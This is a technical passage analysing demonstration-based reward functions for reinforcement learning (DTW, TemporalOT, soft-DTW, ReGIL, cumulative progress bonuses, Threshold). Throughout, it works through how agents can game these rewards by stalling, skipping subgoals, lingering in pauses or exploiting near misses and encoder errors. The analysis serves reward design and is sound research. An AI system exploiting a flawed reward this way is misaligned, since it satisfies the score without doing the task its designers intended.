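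The penalty for crossing a gap between demonstration frames grows roughly with the square of the gap, while the penalty for staying grows only in proportion to it. Speeding up a demonstration widens these gaps, which may be one reason Huey and colleagues' DTW agents averaged 0.21 of the expert's return with normal-speed demonstrations and only 0.01 with sped-up ones. This explanation is only plausible, though, because distances between image embeddings are less regular than distances in a corridor.

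Discounting makes waiting even more attractive. Huey and colleagues do not make this argument or the calculation below, but both follow from the path rules and their training settings.

The staller's penalty of 3 falls on the last one or two steps, however long the episode is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last of eight steps has 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, of the weight of the first. Most of the robot-arm episodes last 125 steps, so their last step has 0.9^124, or about 2 millionths, of the weight of the first. The lever-pulling task lasts 175 steps in the setup of Fu and colleagues, which Huey and colleagues follow, and the last step's relative weight is about 1 in 100 million. Both groups repeat each action twice. If their step counts refer to the simulator's steps rather than the agent's decisions, the last two weights rise to about 0.0015 and 0.0001, which are still negligible.

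Over 125 steps, the staller's average cost is about 1 per step under OT but 3/125, or 0.024, under DTW. The OT cost is higher because OT must match three quarters of the episode to rooms 0, 2 and 3, wherever the agent was. Under DTW, all of the cost comes at the end.

Leaving the room, by contrast, can lower the reward immediately. Suppose the staller tries room 2 at step 3 and then returns to room 1 for the rest of the episode. Its total cost rises from 3 to 4, and the extra 1 falls on step 3, where the discounted weight is 0.81. Trying room 2 and turning back therefore scores worse than never trying. The agent gains only if it goes on and stays there, and that gain arrives at the end of the episode.

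The discounted penalty does grow as the end approaches. Suppose setting off reduces the agent's reward by 1 now but avoids a penalty of 3 at the last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting off is worthwhile only if the last step is at most ten steps away, since 3 × 0.9^10 is about 1.05 and 3 × 0.9^11 is about 0.94. Huey and colleagues give their robot-arm policy the fraction of the episode that has passed as an input, so it could in principle learn to wait and then hurry, as the late finisher does. But if the rest of the task takes longer than ten steps, the agent has no reason to start until it is too late to finish.

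Huey and colleagues show this kind of failure in lever pulling, where an arm trained with DTW gets stuck at an intermediate subgoal. They give an example but do not count how often this happens. The low average return does not show how often agents get stuck either, because an agent that waits and succeeds only at the last step also scores close to 0. Discounting is probably not the whole explanation. They train the humanoid with a discount factor of 0.99 over 120 steps, so a reward at the last step keeps about 30 per cent of its weight, yet the DTW agents achieved only about 5 successful steps per episode.

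### TemporalOT and its timetable

Fu and colleagues took a different route to order. They kept OT's requirement that each demonstration frame receive an equal share of the agent's time, and added a mask that restricts where the matching can go:

M(t, j) = 1 if |t − j| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

The mask is 1 in a band along the diagonal of the distance matrix, and all the weight must go to cells in that band. Fu and colleagues set k = 10, so step 50 of the episode can match frames 40 to 60 of the demonstration. They state that the mask assumes the agent moves at about the same speed as the expert. They also introduced the context cost, the three-frame averaging that Huey and colleagues later adopted.

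TemporalOT averaged a 61 per cent success rate across nine Meta-world tasks, each with two demonstrations and a goal that moved between episodes. Automatic discount scheduling and plain OT with a discount factor of 0.9 both averaged 36 per cent. TemporalOT reached 98 per cent on pushing a bottle with a stick, twice the rate of plain OT, but only 8 per cent on pushing a cylinder to a target, about half the rate of automatic discount scheduling.

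It is harder to say how much of this improvement comes from the mask. When Fu and colleagues removed either the mask or the context cost, performance fell. The mask mattered more for opening a door, and the context cost mattered more for the stick task. But Huey and colleagues, who gave both methods the context cost, found almost no difference on door opening at normal speed (1.22 for OT and 1.20 for TemporalOT, as fractions of the expert's return). Dong and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also found a much smaller advantage for TemporalOT over OT.

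The papers also measure success differently. Fu and colleagues count an episode as successful if the task is solved at the last step, so an agent that waits and finishes just in time gets full credit. Huey and colleagues measure return, which is lower for slow agents.

The ring shows why slowness matters. Its demonstration has half as many frames as the episode has steps, so the band has to be stretched to fit, as it is in Huey and colleagues' version of TemporalOT. The narrowest band matches steps 1 and 2 with room 0, steps 3 and 4 with room 1, and so on. Without the entropy term, the reverser's average cost rises from 0 to 1, and the order of the rooms matters again.

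But the slow walker (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2), the agent from the previous section that never reaches room 3, still has an average cost of only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the finisher and 0.5 for the late finisher. The slow walker wins whatever the width of the band. Widening the band can only lower a trajectory's cost, and a band that covers the whole matrix gives the ordinary OT costs, which are still 0.25 for the slow walker and 0.5 for the finisher.

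Counterexample 3.3 of Huey and colleagues has the same structure. The demonstration jumps several cells at a time. One agent makes steady progress and completes the task, while another spends two steps at each of the earlier subgoals and runs out of time. TemporalOT gives the second agent the higher reward because that agent's timing fits the band.

The sped-up demonstrations create the same problem for the robot arm. Suppose a demonstration has 100 frames, and the first 20 are kept while the other 80 are compressed by a factor of five to ten. The result has 28 to 36 frames, and the first 20 make up 56 to 71 per cent of them. A reward that allots equal time to each frame therefore gives the agent an incentive to spend more than half of its episode on the first fifth of the original motion.

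In the door-opening task, the demonstrator latches on to the handle and then does the rest quickly. Huey and colleagues show a TemporalOT agent that opens the door slowly and fails to complete the task. Its normalised return was 0.08, compared with 1.20 when the demonstration ran at normal speed. They report that successful TemporalOT trajectories produce a matching close to the diagonal, which supports the view that the timetable causes the failure. They suspect that the timetable also hinders the unstable humanoid, because it has to hold each intermediate pose for an equal time.

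Fu and colleagues had already found that TemporalOT was somewhat sensitive to speed. When they kept only every second, third or fourth frame of the basketball demonstration, its success rate fell from 94 per cent to 92, 77 and 44 per cent respectively. They attributed the decline to the missing frames. Stretching the band, as Huey and colleagues do, corrects for an even change of speed like this one, but not for a demonstrator who is slow in one part and fast in another. A wider band tolerates more variation, but Huey and colleagues found that it also lets TemporalOT match steps in the wrong order. To pick the right width, the designer has to know roughly how the timings differ.

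### Changing the path rules

Several variants of DTW and TemporalOT relax or tighten the matching in other ways. The table compares four rules on the ring, again without discounting or an entropy term. Each figure is the total cost over eight steps, so the TemporalOT averages are multiplied by eight.

| Trajectory | DTW | DTW with a band | DTW with a free end | TemporalOT, narrowest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
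| Finisher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Late finisher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow walker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Staller | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Skipper | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Reverser | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Circler | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The banded version uses the Sakoe-Chiba band, which *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* describes as a way to avoid extreme warping. Here it allows one frame either side of an even pace. The band makes little difference to the staller over eight steps, but over 125 steps it would rule out matches with room 1 for the last quarter of the episode, and the staller's penalty would be at least 31 instead of 3. A band therefore makes the penalty for waiting grow with the length of the wait. But it also penalises the finisher, which reaches room 3 before the band allows a match with it, so the late finisher now scores higher than the finisher.

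Fu and colleagues tried a mask for TemporalOT that moves with the agent. They centred it on the most similar demonstration frame, but didn't let the centre get ahead of the agent's step number. It did slightly better than the fixed mask. A moving mask no longer ties the agent to a timetable, but it also stops moving when the agent waits.

Freeing the end of the path has the opposite effect from a band. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) evaluates trained robots with a relaxed DTW that lets the end of one trajectory match an earlier point in the other and lets the matching skip some frames. This suits the paper's reference motions, which are rough and partly impossible, but the same rule would be risky as a reward. With a free end, the staller's DTW distance drops to 0, and so does that of an agent that never leaves room 0. If the path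 could also skip demonstration frames, the skipper's penalty would disappear too.

In *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) use a reward with a free end to train simulated flies, newts and silkmoths to move like recorded animals. The penalty at each step is the smallest running total in that step's row, min_j W(t, j). A mistake stays in the running total, so the agent is penalized for it again at every later step. The reverser's penalties would be 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, a sum of 17, while the staller would have a total penalty of 0.

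Fujii and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a true task reward of 1 for reaching the target, which a motionless agent does not get. Contact with the target also ends the episode, so the penalty stops accumulating. In their artificial chase task, the trained pursuers caught their target in almost every run. This shows that DTW can work alongside a task reward, but it gives little indication of what an agent would do with the DTW penalty alone.

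### Matching only the recent past

*ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) frees both ends of the alignment path and aligns only the agent's last five frames. At each step, the method finds the five demonstration frames most similar to the current image and takes the latest of these as a limit. It then searches the demonstration up to that limit for the stretch that best fits the agent's last five frames. The reward is minus the cost of this alignment, divided by five. It depends only on what has already happened, so the agent receives it immediately and later events cannot change it.

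Order still matters within the five frames, so an agent that keeps moving backwards keeps losing reward. But an agent that rests for at least five steps in each room loses reward only around each move. The agent that skips from room 0 to room 3 likewise loses reward only while that jump is among the last five frames.

An agent then loses no reward by waiting. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that replays the demonstration perfectly receives the maximum reward at every step. In the ring, the staller and an agent that never leaves room 0 also receive the maximum, since five identical frames can all match the same demonstration frame. If the method used one recent frame instead of five, its reward would be the nearest-frame reward, which led to no successes in Dong and colleagues' online tests.

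Taking the latest of several similar frames is meant to stop the agent from matching states that look right but don't advance the task. This helps in practice, since the average success rate over two simulated benchmarks fell from 0.50 to about 0.43 when Zhang and colleagues used only the nearest frame. But the chosen frame only limits how far ahead the match may reach. The alignment can still end on an earlier frame, so a waiting agent keeps its full reward.

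Even so, ReGIL's robots learned to do their tasks. With one demonstration and less than an hour of practice per task, a real robot arm succeeded in 97 per cent of trials when the target was where the demonstration had it and in 80 per cent when it moved. This is probably mostly due to parts of the method other than the reward. ReGIL's demonstration includes the expert's actions, and early in training the robot replays the actions that belong to the matched frames. It stores the episodes that succeed, and an extra training term pulls the policy towards them before fading out. An agent that starts from successful behaviour has less need to discover for itself how to stop waiting.

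The paper's comparisons support this reading. Without guided exploration, the policy failed on LIBERO, the benchmark with longer tasks, even though the reward was the same. On the real robot with moving targets, imitating the stored successes alone achieved 68 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 80 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

Zhang and colleagues also compared rewards while keeping the guided exploration fixed. Their local alignment outperformed TemporalOT on Meta-world and did about equally well on LIBERO, and both clearly beat a reward based on similarity to a single frame. Local alignment therefore seems to be a useful signal for an agent that already succeeds some of the time. An agent that has to discover the task from the reward alone still risks learning to wait, and the risk is greater than under ordinary DTW, which at least penalizes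 a stalling agent at the end.

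## What does soft alignment change?

Dynamic time warping (DTW) scores an episode by the alignment with the demonstration that has the smallest total distance. Soft-DTW blends all possible alignments, giving the most weight to those with small total distances. This makes the reward change more gradually with the agent's behaviour, which helps when the distances are noisy. With soft alignment, an agent can also gain by pausing where the demonstrator paused, and a perfect copy of the demonstration may no longer get the best score.

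### Blending the alignments

When two alignments of the same episode have almost the same total cost, a tiny change in one camera image can make DTW switch from one to the other. The total cost hardly changes, but the reward at individual steps can jump because some frames are now matched to different frames.

Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, had a related problem. They wanted to fit curves by gradient descent, and the gradient of DTW jumps at such a switch. Their solution was to replace the minimum with a smoothed one:

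softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −g · log Σ_i exp(−a_i / g)

The parameter g sets the amount of smoothing, and at g = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary minimum. At g = 1, the soft minimum of 1 and 10 is almost exactly 1, but the soft minimum of 1 and 1 is about 0.31. A tie lowers the result, which causes most of the problems described below.

Soft-DTW is the soft minimum of the total costs of all alignments. An eight-step episode and a four-frame demonstration have 575 possible alignments, and the number grows exponentially with length. The running-total table for DTW can compute soft-DTW without listing them all if each cell uses a soft minimum instead of a minimum.

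The method also gives every alignment a share proportional to exp(−c/g), where c is the alignment's total cost, and the shares add up to 1. Let E(t, j) be the combined share of the alignments that match agent frame t with demonstration frame j. Cuturi and Blondel show that E, the average of the alignments weighted by their shares, is also the gradient of soft-DTW. If the distance D(t, j) rises by a tiny amount, the soft-DTW value rises by E(t, j) times that amount.

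Most reinforcement learning doesn't use this gradient, because the agent's frames come from a simulator or a camera and the training algorithm treats the reward as a plain number. The differentiability that made soft-DTW attractive for fitting curves is therefore not a reason to use it as a reward, although smoother rewards may still be easier to learn from.

### Two different rewards

A designer can build two rewards from soft-DTW. One is the soft-DTW value itself with a minus sign, which is a single number for the whole episode. The other puts the averaged alignment into the usual formula and gives a reward at each step:

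r(t) = −Σ_j E(t, j) · D(t, j)

The two differ by an entropy term:

soft-DTW value = Σ_t Σ_j E(t, j) · D(t, j) − g · H

Here H is the entropy of the shares, which grows when many alignments have similar shares. The value therefore improves when the agent's frames get closer to the demonstration and when more alignments become about equally good. The averaged cost does not directly reward the second change.

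Suppose the demonstration shows frame A and then frame B, at distance 1 from each other, and the agent copies it exactly. There are three possible alignments: the direct one, with a cost of 0, and two detours that match A with B along the way, with a cost of 1 each. DTW gives this perfect copy a value of 0. At g = 1, soft-DTW gives it −log(1 + 2e⁻¹), or about −0.55, and the averaged cost is 0.42, because each detour has a weight of 21 per cent in the average.

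The value and the averaged cost also differ in timing. If the designer gives the value as a reward at the end of a long episode, discounting reduces it to almost nothing for early decisions, whereas the averaged cost provides a reward at each step.

### Why a pause can pay

Suppose the demonstrator stands still for three identical frames. An agent that also stands there for three steps can align with them in 13 ways, each with zero cost. The soft minimum of those 13 costs is −g · log 13, or about −2.56g. An agent that passes through in one step has only one zero-cost alignment and scores 0. An agent that stays for five steps has 41 and scores −3.71g, and the score keeps improving the longer the agent waits.

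Pauses like this are common in real demonstrations. The video of Huey and colleagues' stick-and-bottle task has long pauses before the arm picks up the stick. If twenty frames of such a video looked identical, an agent that waited there for twenty steps would earn about 31g more than one that passed through in a single step.

Suppose the demonstrator in the four-room example stays in room 1 for three frames, so the demonstration is 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The table gives undiscounted costs over the eight steps, and lower is better.

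| Trajectory | DTW | Soft-DTW value, g = 0.1 | Soft-DTW value, g = 1 | Averaged cost, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 0 | 0.00 | −2.95 | 2.79 |
| Late finisher | 0 | −0.37 | −5.99 | 1.89 |
| Staller | 3 | 2.45 | −3.69 | 4.15 |

With light smoothing, the late finisher moves slightly ahead of the finisher, because it waits where the demonstrator waited. With g = 1, the staller also overtakes the finisher, although it never sees rooms 2 and 3. The finisher and staller now form a hackable pair, which they did not under DTW.

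A second effect also helps the staller. When g is very large, all alignments have nearly equal shares, so the value ranks episodes of the same length by their average cost over every alignment. The best place to stand is then the room closest to the demonstration as a whole, which here is room 1. At g = 1, the averaged cost still ranks the finisher ahead of the staller, but it too is biased towards the late finisher.

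The amount of smoothing depends only on the ratio between g and the distances, so g = 1 is not necessarily an extreme setting. Neighbouring rooms are 1 apart. If an encoder put the corresponding images only 0.1 apart, g = 0.1 would smooth just as heavily as g = 1 does in the ring.

### Why a perfect copy can lose

*Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (Blondel, Mensch and Vert, 2020) proves that the bias is more general. If the cost is the squared distance between frames, soft-DTW is never at its lowest when the two sequences are equal, so for any demonstration, some other trajectory scores better than an exact copy.

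Take a demonstration that moves from position 0 to position 1 in two frames, with half the squared distance as the cost and g = 1. An exact copy has a soft-DTW value of −0.79. An agent that moves only from 0.23 to 0.77 gets a better (lower) value, −0.86, with just over half the movement. Each of its frames is slightly off from the matching demonstration frame but closer to the other one, which lowers the cost of alignments that also pair mismatched frames.

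Blondel and colleagues call this a denoising effect and note that it can be useful for removing small wiggles when averaging noisy curves. But in a robot's movement, a small wiggle might be the short push that presses a button. The barycentric reward in Zou and colleagues' walking experiment had a similar weakness, because its averaged target had almost no leg movement. That reward came from optimal transport, though, so the experiment is only a parallel.

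### What the corrected divergence repairs

Blondel and colleagues' correction subtracts what each sequence scores against itself. If S(X, Y) is the soft-DTW value of agent X and demonstration Y, the soft-DTW divergence is

S(X, Y) − ½ · S(X, X) − ½ · S(Y, Y)

An exact copy now scores 0 by construction. In the example with positions 0 and 1, the agent that falls short scores 0.04, so copying is better again.

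The correction also removes the unlimited credit for waiting. When an agent stands still, its sequence can be aligned with itself in many ways, so its own term S(X, X) becomes very negative, and subtracting half of it raises the agent's cost. The next table shows this for a demonstrator who stands in one room for three frames.

| Agent's steps in the room | Free alignments | Soft-DTW value | Divergence |
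|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.28g |
| 2 | 5 | −1.61g | 0.22g |
| 3 | 13 | −2.56g | 0 |
| 5 | 41 | −3.71g | 0.45g |
| 8 | 113 | −4.73g | 1.95g |

The best choice is now to wait exactly as long as the demonstrator did. This fixes the bias but gives up some of the tolerance for differences in pace that was the reason to use time warping. In the ring with the pausing demonstrator, the divergence at g = 1 is 0.41 for the late finisher, 3.39 for the finisher and 3.64 for the staller. The finisher again ranks ahead of the staller, but only slightly, and its divergence is much higher than the late finisher's because it is quick. If the real task is to finish as soon as possible, the corrected measure still rewards the wrong pace.

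The guarantees also depend on the cost function. Blondel and colleagues prove that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only for equal sequences, when the cost is either a modified squared distance or the absolute difference between single numbers. For the ordinary squared distance, they prove only that an exact copy is a stationary point, where very small changes do not alter the score to first order. Based on numerical tests, they conjecture that the stronger result holds here too. Their theorem does not cover the cosine distance that robot-arm rewards often use. Where it does apply, equal sequences must have the same length, so an eight-step episode can never score zero against a six-frame demonstration.

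### Three places to put the softness

Soft-DTW is soft about which alignment is right. Two other rewards are soft about something else.

| What is soft | Parameter | What it gains | What an agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment (soft-DTW) | g | Step rewards change gradually when two alignments nearly tie | Long pauses, and under the value also shortened movements |
| The coupling (OT) | ε | Faster computation, and less dependence on any single distance | Credit for being fairly close to the demonstration on average |
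| Whether a frame counts as reached | λ | A signal before the agent gets there | Near misses |

Blondel and colleagues point out that the entropy term in optimal transport (OT) measures the spread of the individual matches, whereas in soft-DTW it measures the spread over whole alignments. The usual OT reward also excludes the entropy and counts only the distances, so it resembles the averaged cost more than the soft-DTW value and does not directly reward an agent for having many possible matches.

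Softening the coupling mainly weakens the signal. With the original ring demonstration, setting ε to 1 raises the reverser's average OT cost from 0 to 0.54 and the finisher's from 0.5 to about 0.68. The reverser's cost is still lower, but by a smaller margin. An agent that never leaves room 0 has a cost of 1 at any ε. As ε grows, the other costs approach 1 too, because every room is on average one move from the demonstration's frames, so in the limit the agent has no reason to prefer one behavior over another.

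The third kind of softness replaces a yes-or-no test with an exponential. An agent at distance D from a frame gets credit of exp(−λD) for reaching it, so a larger λ is stricter. Huey and colleagues use λ = 1 in their ordered-coverage reward. An agent in a room next to the target (D = 1) then gets 37 per cent of the credit for reaching it, and an agent in the opposite room (D = 2) gets 14 per cent. If an encoder maps an image of a hand beside a stick to a point only 0.05 from an image of a hand holding the stick, the agent gets 95 per cent of the credit without gripping anything.

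These methods deal with noise in different ways, but none of them can correct an error that the encoder makes every time. Fu and colleagues warn that costs based on cosine similarity between pairs of frames can be inaccurate as well as noisy. Blending several matches reduces the effect of one bad distance, but if the encoder barely registers the stick, every match will be wrong in the same direction, and the agent can rely on that error.

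### Where the evidence comes from

The biases of soft-DTW and the rankings in the ring are mathematical results. They show which trajectories score better, but not whether a learning agent would find them. The main tests of g use curves.

Cuturi and Blondel used soft-DTW and DBA, an established averaging method, to compute average curves for 79 datasets, and compared the results by ordinary DTW cost. Starting from random curves, soft-DTW did better on 41 per cent of the datasets at g = 1, on 94 per cent at 0.1 and on all of them at 0.01. But on a set of heartbeat recordings, the average curve at 0.01 had a kink that none of the originals had, while the curve at g = 1 looked right. The search can get stuck if there is too little smoothing, but adding too much changes the objective. A robot designer would face the same trade-off, with an agent that looks for weaknesses in the score.

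Classification results support the divergence. Blondel and colleagues assigned each curve in 84 datasets to the class of its nearest neighbour. The divergence was at least 99 per cent as accurate as soft-DTW on 87 per cent of the datasets, while soft-DTW was at least 99 per cent as accurate as the divergence on only 53 per cent. They also tested a divergence that weights all alignments equally, which is the limit of very heavy smoothing for sequences of equal length, and it did worse than plain DTW. *Soft-MSM* (2026), a paper on comparing time series, repeats the criticism of soft-DTW and gives the same correction.

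*SURE* (2026) also uses the divergence, but for supervised learning. It trains a robot policy to predict short sequences of actions and compares them with the demonstrated ones using the divergence, so that a small difference in timing does not count as a large error. Training corrects the policy towards the demonstrated actions, and the policy does not search for other actions that might score well, so success in this setting provides little evidence about reward hacking.

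Wang and colleagues use soft-DTW as a reward and treat DTW as the special case with no smoothing. They report higher success and stable training for soft-DTW combined with a cumulative bonus, so it is unclear how much the softness contributes. Few published experiments, if any, seem to compare agents trained at several values of g. Whether robots learn to pause because of the entropy term is therefore an open question.

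The entropy weight of OT has received a little more attention. Zhu and colleagues list a poorly scaled entropy term among the choices that can determine whether an OT method works. Huey and colleagues used different values of ε for the robot arm and the humanoid, but the tasks and encoders also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ε. *Imitation Learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (2020) trained agents on a reward from entropy-softened OT, but varied the distance measure rather than ε. Training was more stable with a fixed cosine distance than with a learned one, but performance was poor.

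*Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) compares several values of ε directly, though it uses OT for policy learning rather than to score agents against a demonstration. It first divides the costs by their mean, so a given ε has a similar effect on every task. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 made almost no difference on a maze task (94.0 and 93.9) but lowered the score on a scene-manipulation task from 97.5 to 82.9. On a task with two cubes, the smallest value, 0.01, did best. If demonstration rewards behave similarly, no single ε will suit every task.

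Trained agents provide some evidence about the exponential, though it does not isolate the effect of softness. *FOCUS* (2026) compared several ways to turn OT distances into rewards for simulated walkers. When training included a critic, a network that estimates future reward, agents given plain negative distances earned almost nothing on three tasks. *FOCUS* therefore chose an exponential reward. But removing the critic improved the results with negative distances on all four tasks, so the learning algorithm was part of the problem. The sign of the reward may also matter, because an exponential is always positive, while negative distances can favor short episodes if a fall ends the episode.

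Huey and colleagues also tested a hard alternative, which moves on to the next subgoal only when the agent comes close enough to the current one. On sped-up demonstrations, it averaged 0.16 of the expert's return, against 0.49 for their soft ordered-coverage reward without pretraining. The two rewards also differ in other ways, so softness may not account for the whole gap. On the task of pushing a small cylinder to a target, the hard rule did slightly better, with 0.07 against 0.02. Huey and colleagues attribute this to noise. The cylinder takes up so little of the image that the distances are unreliable, and a rule that ignores weak matches exposes the agent to less of that noise.

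## What does a cumulative bonus do to the agent's incentives?

An agent trained with dynamic time warping (DTW) can wait at an early step because the penalty for not finishing comes only at the end of the episode. A cumulative bonus adds reward at every step, and the amount grows as the agent progresses through the demonstration, so an agent that waits immediately gets less reward than one that advances. But the bonus can also make skipping steps more rewarding than completing them, and in episodes that end on success, it can make waiting more attractive than it would be without the bonus.

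### DTW+ and SDTW+

Wang and colleagues propose two rewards of this kind. DTW+ adds the bonus to DTW, and SDTW+ adds it to soft-DTW. According to their poster, the alignment enforces the order of the steps and the bonus reduces reward hacking. The poster describes the bonus only as "based on the learner's progress at time t", without a formula. It gives no figures for the higher success and stable training mentioned earlier, and it lists a theoretical analysis of reward hacking as future work.

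The bonus may not explain those results. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder and added an estimate of its uncertainty, and either change could have helped. In their ICML 2025 paper on misaligned videos, the same five researchers (Huey and colleagues) test plain DTW but not DTW+ or SDTW+. The incentives therefore have to be worked out by analysis, starting with the simplest bonus that fits the description.

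### Paying for the level of progress

Let p(t) be the number of the demonstration frame closest to the agent at step t, and let b set the size of the bonus. The reward is then

r(t) = −(DTW cost at step t) + b · p(t)

A cumulative bonus rewards the agent at every step for its current level of progress. In the four-room example, an agent in room 3 receives 3b for each step it spends there. A difference-based bonus would reward only the change in progress. *TimeRewarder* draws the same distinction between learned rewards that output cumulative progress and those that output a reward for each step.

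The table gives the undiscounted total over eight steps. The last column uses a stricter measure of progress, explained below.

| Trajectory | DTW cost | Total, nearest frame | Total, frames reached in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 0 | 18b | 18b |
| Late finisher | 0 | 10b | 10b |
| Slow walker | 1 | 10b − 1 | 10b − 1 |
| Staller | 3 | 7b − 3 | 7b − 3 |
| Skipper | 2 | 21b − 2 | −2 |
| Reverser | 6 | 12b − 6 | 2b − 6 |
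| Circler | 4 | 12b − 4 | 18b − 4 |

DTW gave the finisher and the late finisher the same perfect score. Any positive b gives the finisher the higher score, so the bonus discourages this kind of waiting.

Discounting makes the improvement larger. In a 125-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9, the staller's final penalty is negligible, but the bonus gives the finisher an advantage of about 15.4b over the staller, nearly all from the first few dozen steps. Even a small bonus therefore far outweighs the DTW penalty for not finishing.

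A very small bonus may still fail when the demonstration has gaps. In the earlier corridor with a five-cell gap, the agent crosses four cells that match neither frame, which lowers its return by about 4.6 with a discount factor of 0.9. Once it is closer to the final frame, it receives an extra b per step, which adds about 7.3b to its return if the episode is long. Crossing therefore increases the agent's return only if b is above about 0.64.

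### A new reason to skip

The skipper goes straight from room 0 to room 3 and collects the largest bonus from the second step onwards. Its total exceeds the finisher's when 21b − 2 > 18b, which means b > 2/3. DTW alone ranks the finisher first, so the bonus creates a new hackable pair.

The skipper overtakes the late finisher at a much smaller b, 2/11 or about 0.18. The late finisher completes the sequence and the skipper misses half of it, so a larger b violates subgoal coverage. A smaller b also violates it, because the circler completes the sequence but scores above the staller only if b is greater than 0.2. So no value of b ranks all three completed sequences above all the incomplete ones.

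Skipping becomes more attractive if the skipped parts of the task are slow. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to get through each middle room, while the demonstration still has one frame per room. The skipper's DTW penalty stays at 2, but it now collects the highest bonus for 40 steps while the finisher is still on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of b above which skipping earns more than finishing falls from 0.73 to about 0.11. A task that combined these slow rooms with the corridor's five-cell gap would have no suitable b, since b would have to be above 0.64 for the agent to cross the gap and below about 0.11 for it not to take the shortcut.

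Taking the progress number from the DTW alignment doesn't solve the problem. The alignment has to include every demonstration frame, so it matches the skipper's first two steps with all four frames. If p(t) is the latest frame matched at step t, the skipper's total becomes 22b − 2, which beats the finisher's total at b = 1/2.

An agent can also exploit a demonstration that ends where it began. Suppose the demonstrator goes through rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 and returns to room 0. The first and last frames are identical, and if the progress measure breaks the tie in favour of the last one, an agent that never leaves room 0 gets the maximum bonus at every step. Its total is 32b − 4, against 26b for an agent that completes the circuit and then stays in room 0, so never leaving earns more when b is above 2/3. Many ordinary tasks end where they began, such as those in which an arm returns to its resting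 position, and Wang and colleagues list periodic tasks as future work.

### Counting only frames reached in order

A stricter measure removes these exploits. Let p(t) instead be the highest n such that the agent has reached frames 0 through n in order. The skipper has reached frame 0 but never frame 1, so its progress stays at zero even in room 3. An agent that stays at home in the circular task also earns no bonus.

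With this measure, the finisher has the highest score of any possible trajectory for any positive b and any positive discount factor. It reaches every frame at the earliest possible step, so no other agent can have a higher bonus at any step, and its DTW cost is zero. When b is above 3/8, the finisher, the late finisher and the circler all score higher than the four agents that don't complete the sequence.

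However, the count never goes down, so the circler keeps its full bonus after it leaves room 3. Only the DTW cost separates its reward from the finisher's. When b is above 1/2, the circler gets a higher reward than the late finisher. A designer who wants the agent to stay at the end has to make the reward depend on where the agent is now as well as on what it has done, as the ordered-coverage reward of Huey and colleagues does.

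Soft-DTW needs a somewhat larger bonus to offset its credit for pauses. In the earlier example with the pausing demonstrator and g = 1, if the bonus counts rooms reached in order, the finisher again outscores the staller once b exceeds about 0.07 and the late finisher once b exceeds about 0.38. SDTW+ could therefore correct this bias, but the b required depends on the length of the pauses and the amount of smoothing.

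In the ring, it is obvious whether an agent has reached a room. With camera images, someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. A strict test may stop the count at a frame the robot can't reproduce, and a loose one may credit the arm with a grasp it never made.

### The Threshold reward

Threshold, the hard rule from the previous section that Huey and colleagues used as a baseline, is the most similar published method to DTW+ with ordered counting. Its reward is the number of subgoals completed plus a score for closeness to the current one. The current subgoal counts as completed only after that score passes 0.90 for the robot arm or 0.70 for the humanoid.

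Completing a subgoal raises the agent's reward per step only if the bonus is larger than the resulting drop in its closeness score. Suppose an agent about to complete a subgoal has a closeness score of 0.89, and its closeness to the next subgoal would be 0.2. Completing the subgoal adds 1 to the count and takes 0.69 off the closeness score, so the agent gains 0.31 per step. If each completed subgoal were worth 0.5, the agent would lose 0.19 per step and do better by staying just below the threshold. A bonus per subgoal at least as large as the full range of the closeness score prevents this.

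The table compares Threshold with DTW and optimal transport (OT). The robot-arm figures are fractions of the expert's return, and the humanoid figures are successful steps out of 120.

| Test | DTW | Threshold | OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, sped-up demonstrations | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Robot arm, normal speed | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid | 5.1 | 10.4 | 14.7 |

Threshold had a higher average than DTW in all three tests, which fits the idea that rewarding progress reduces stalling. The results on individual tasks make that explanation less convincing. On sped-up demonstrations, about 84 per cent of Threshold's total came from opening a window, closing a door and pressing a button. At normal speed, Threshold did better on four tasks and DTW did better on five, including all three hard ones. On the humanoid, DTW did better on two of the four poses. OT, which ignores order, beat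 both in two of the three tests.

The door-opening task may show the danger of a hard test. Threshold achieved 0.91 of the expert's return when the demonstration ran at normal speed, but none when it was sped up. The agent may have failed to get close enough to one of the remaining frames, which would have stopped the count from rising. This is a guess, because Huey and colleagues do not report where the count stopped.

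These results don't isolate the effect of the bonus, because Threshold differs from DTW in several other ways. Threshold does no alignment, compares the agent with one frame at a time, and can give the reward immediately. A direct test would keep the DTW reward fixed and train agents with several values of b, including zero.

In the humanoid experiment, Huey and colleagues also estimate how confident the image encoder is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply the matching reward by that number. Low confidence therefore lowers a positive reward, such as Threshold's, but raises a negative one by bringing it closer to zero. For example, a distance of 2 gives a reward of −2 at full confidence but −0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. If the DTW agents received their reward in this form, as the description suggests, they had an incentive to get into positions that the encoder did not recognise. The separate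 reward for staying upright would have worked against this incentive, but part of Threshold's advantage could still come from its reward being positive.

### Positive rewards, negative rewards and the end of the episode

If all episodes have the same length, the sign of the reward doesn't matter. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every trajectory's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This fails if the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends.

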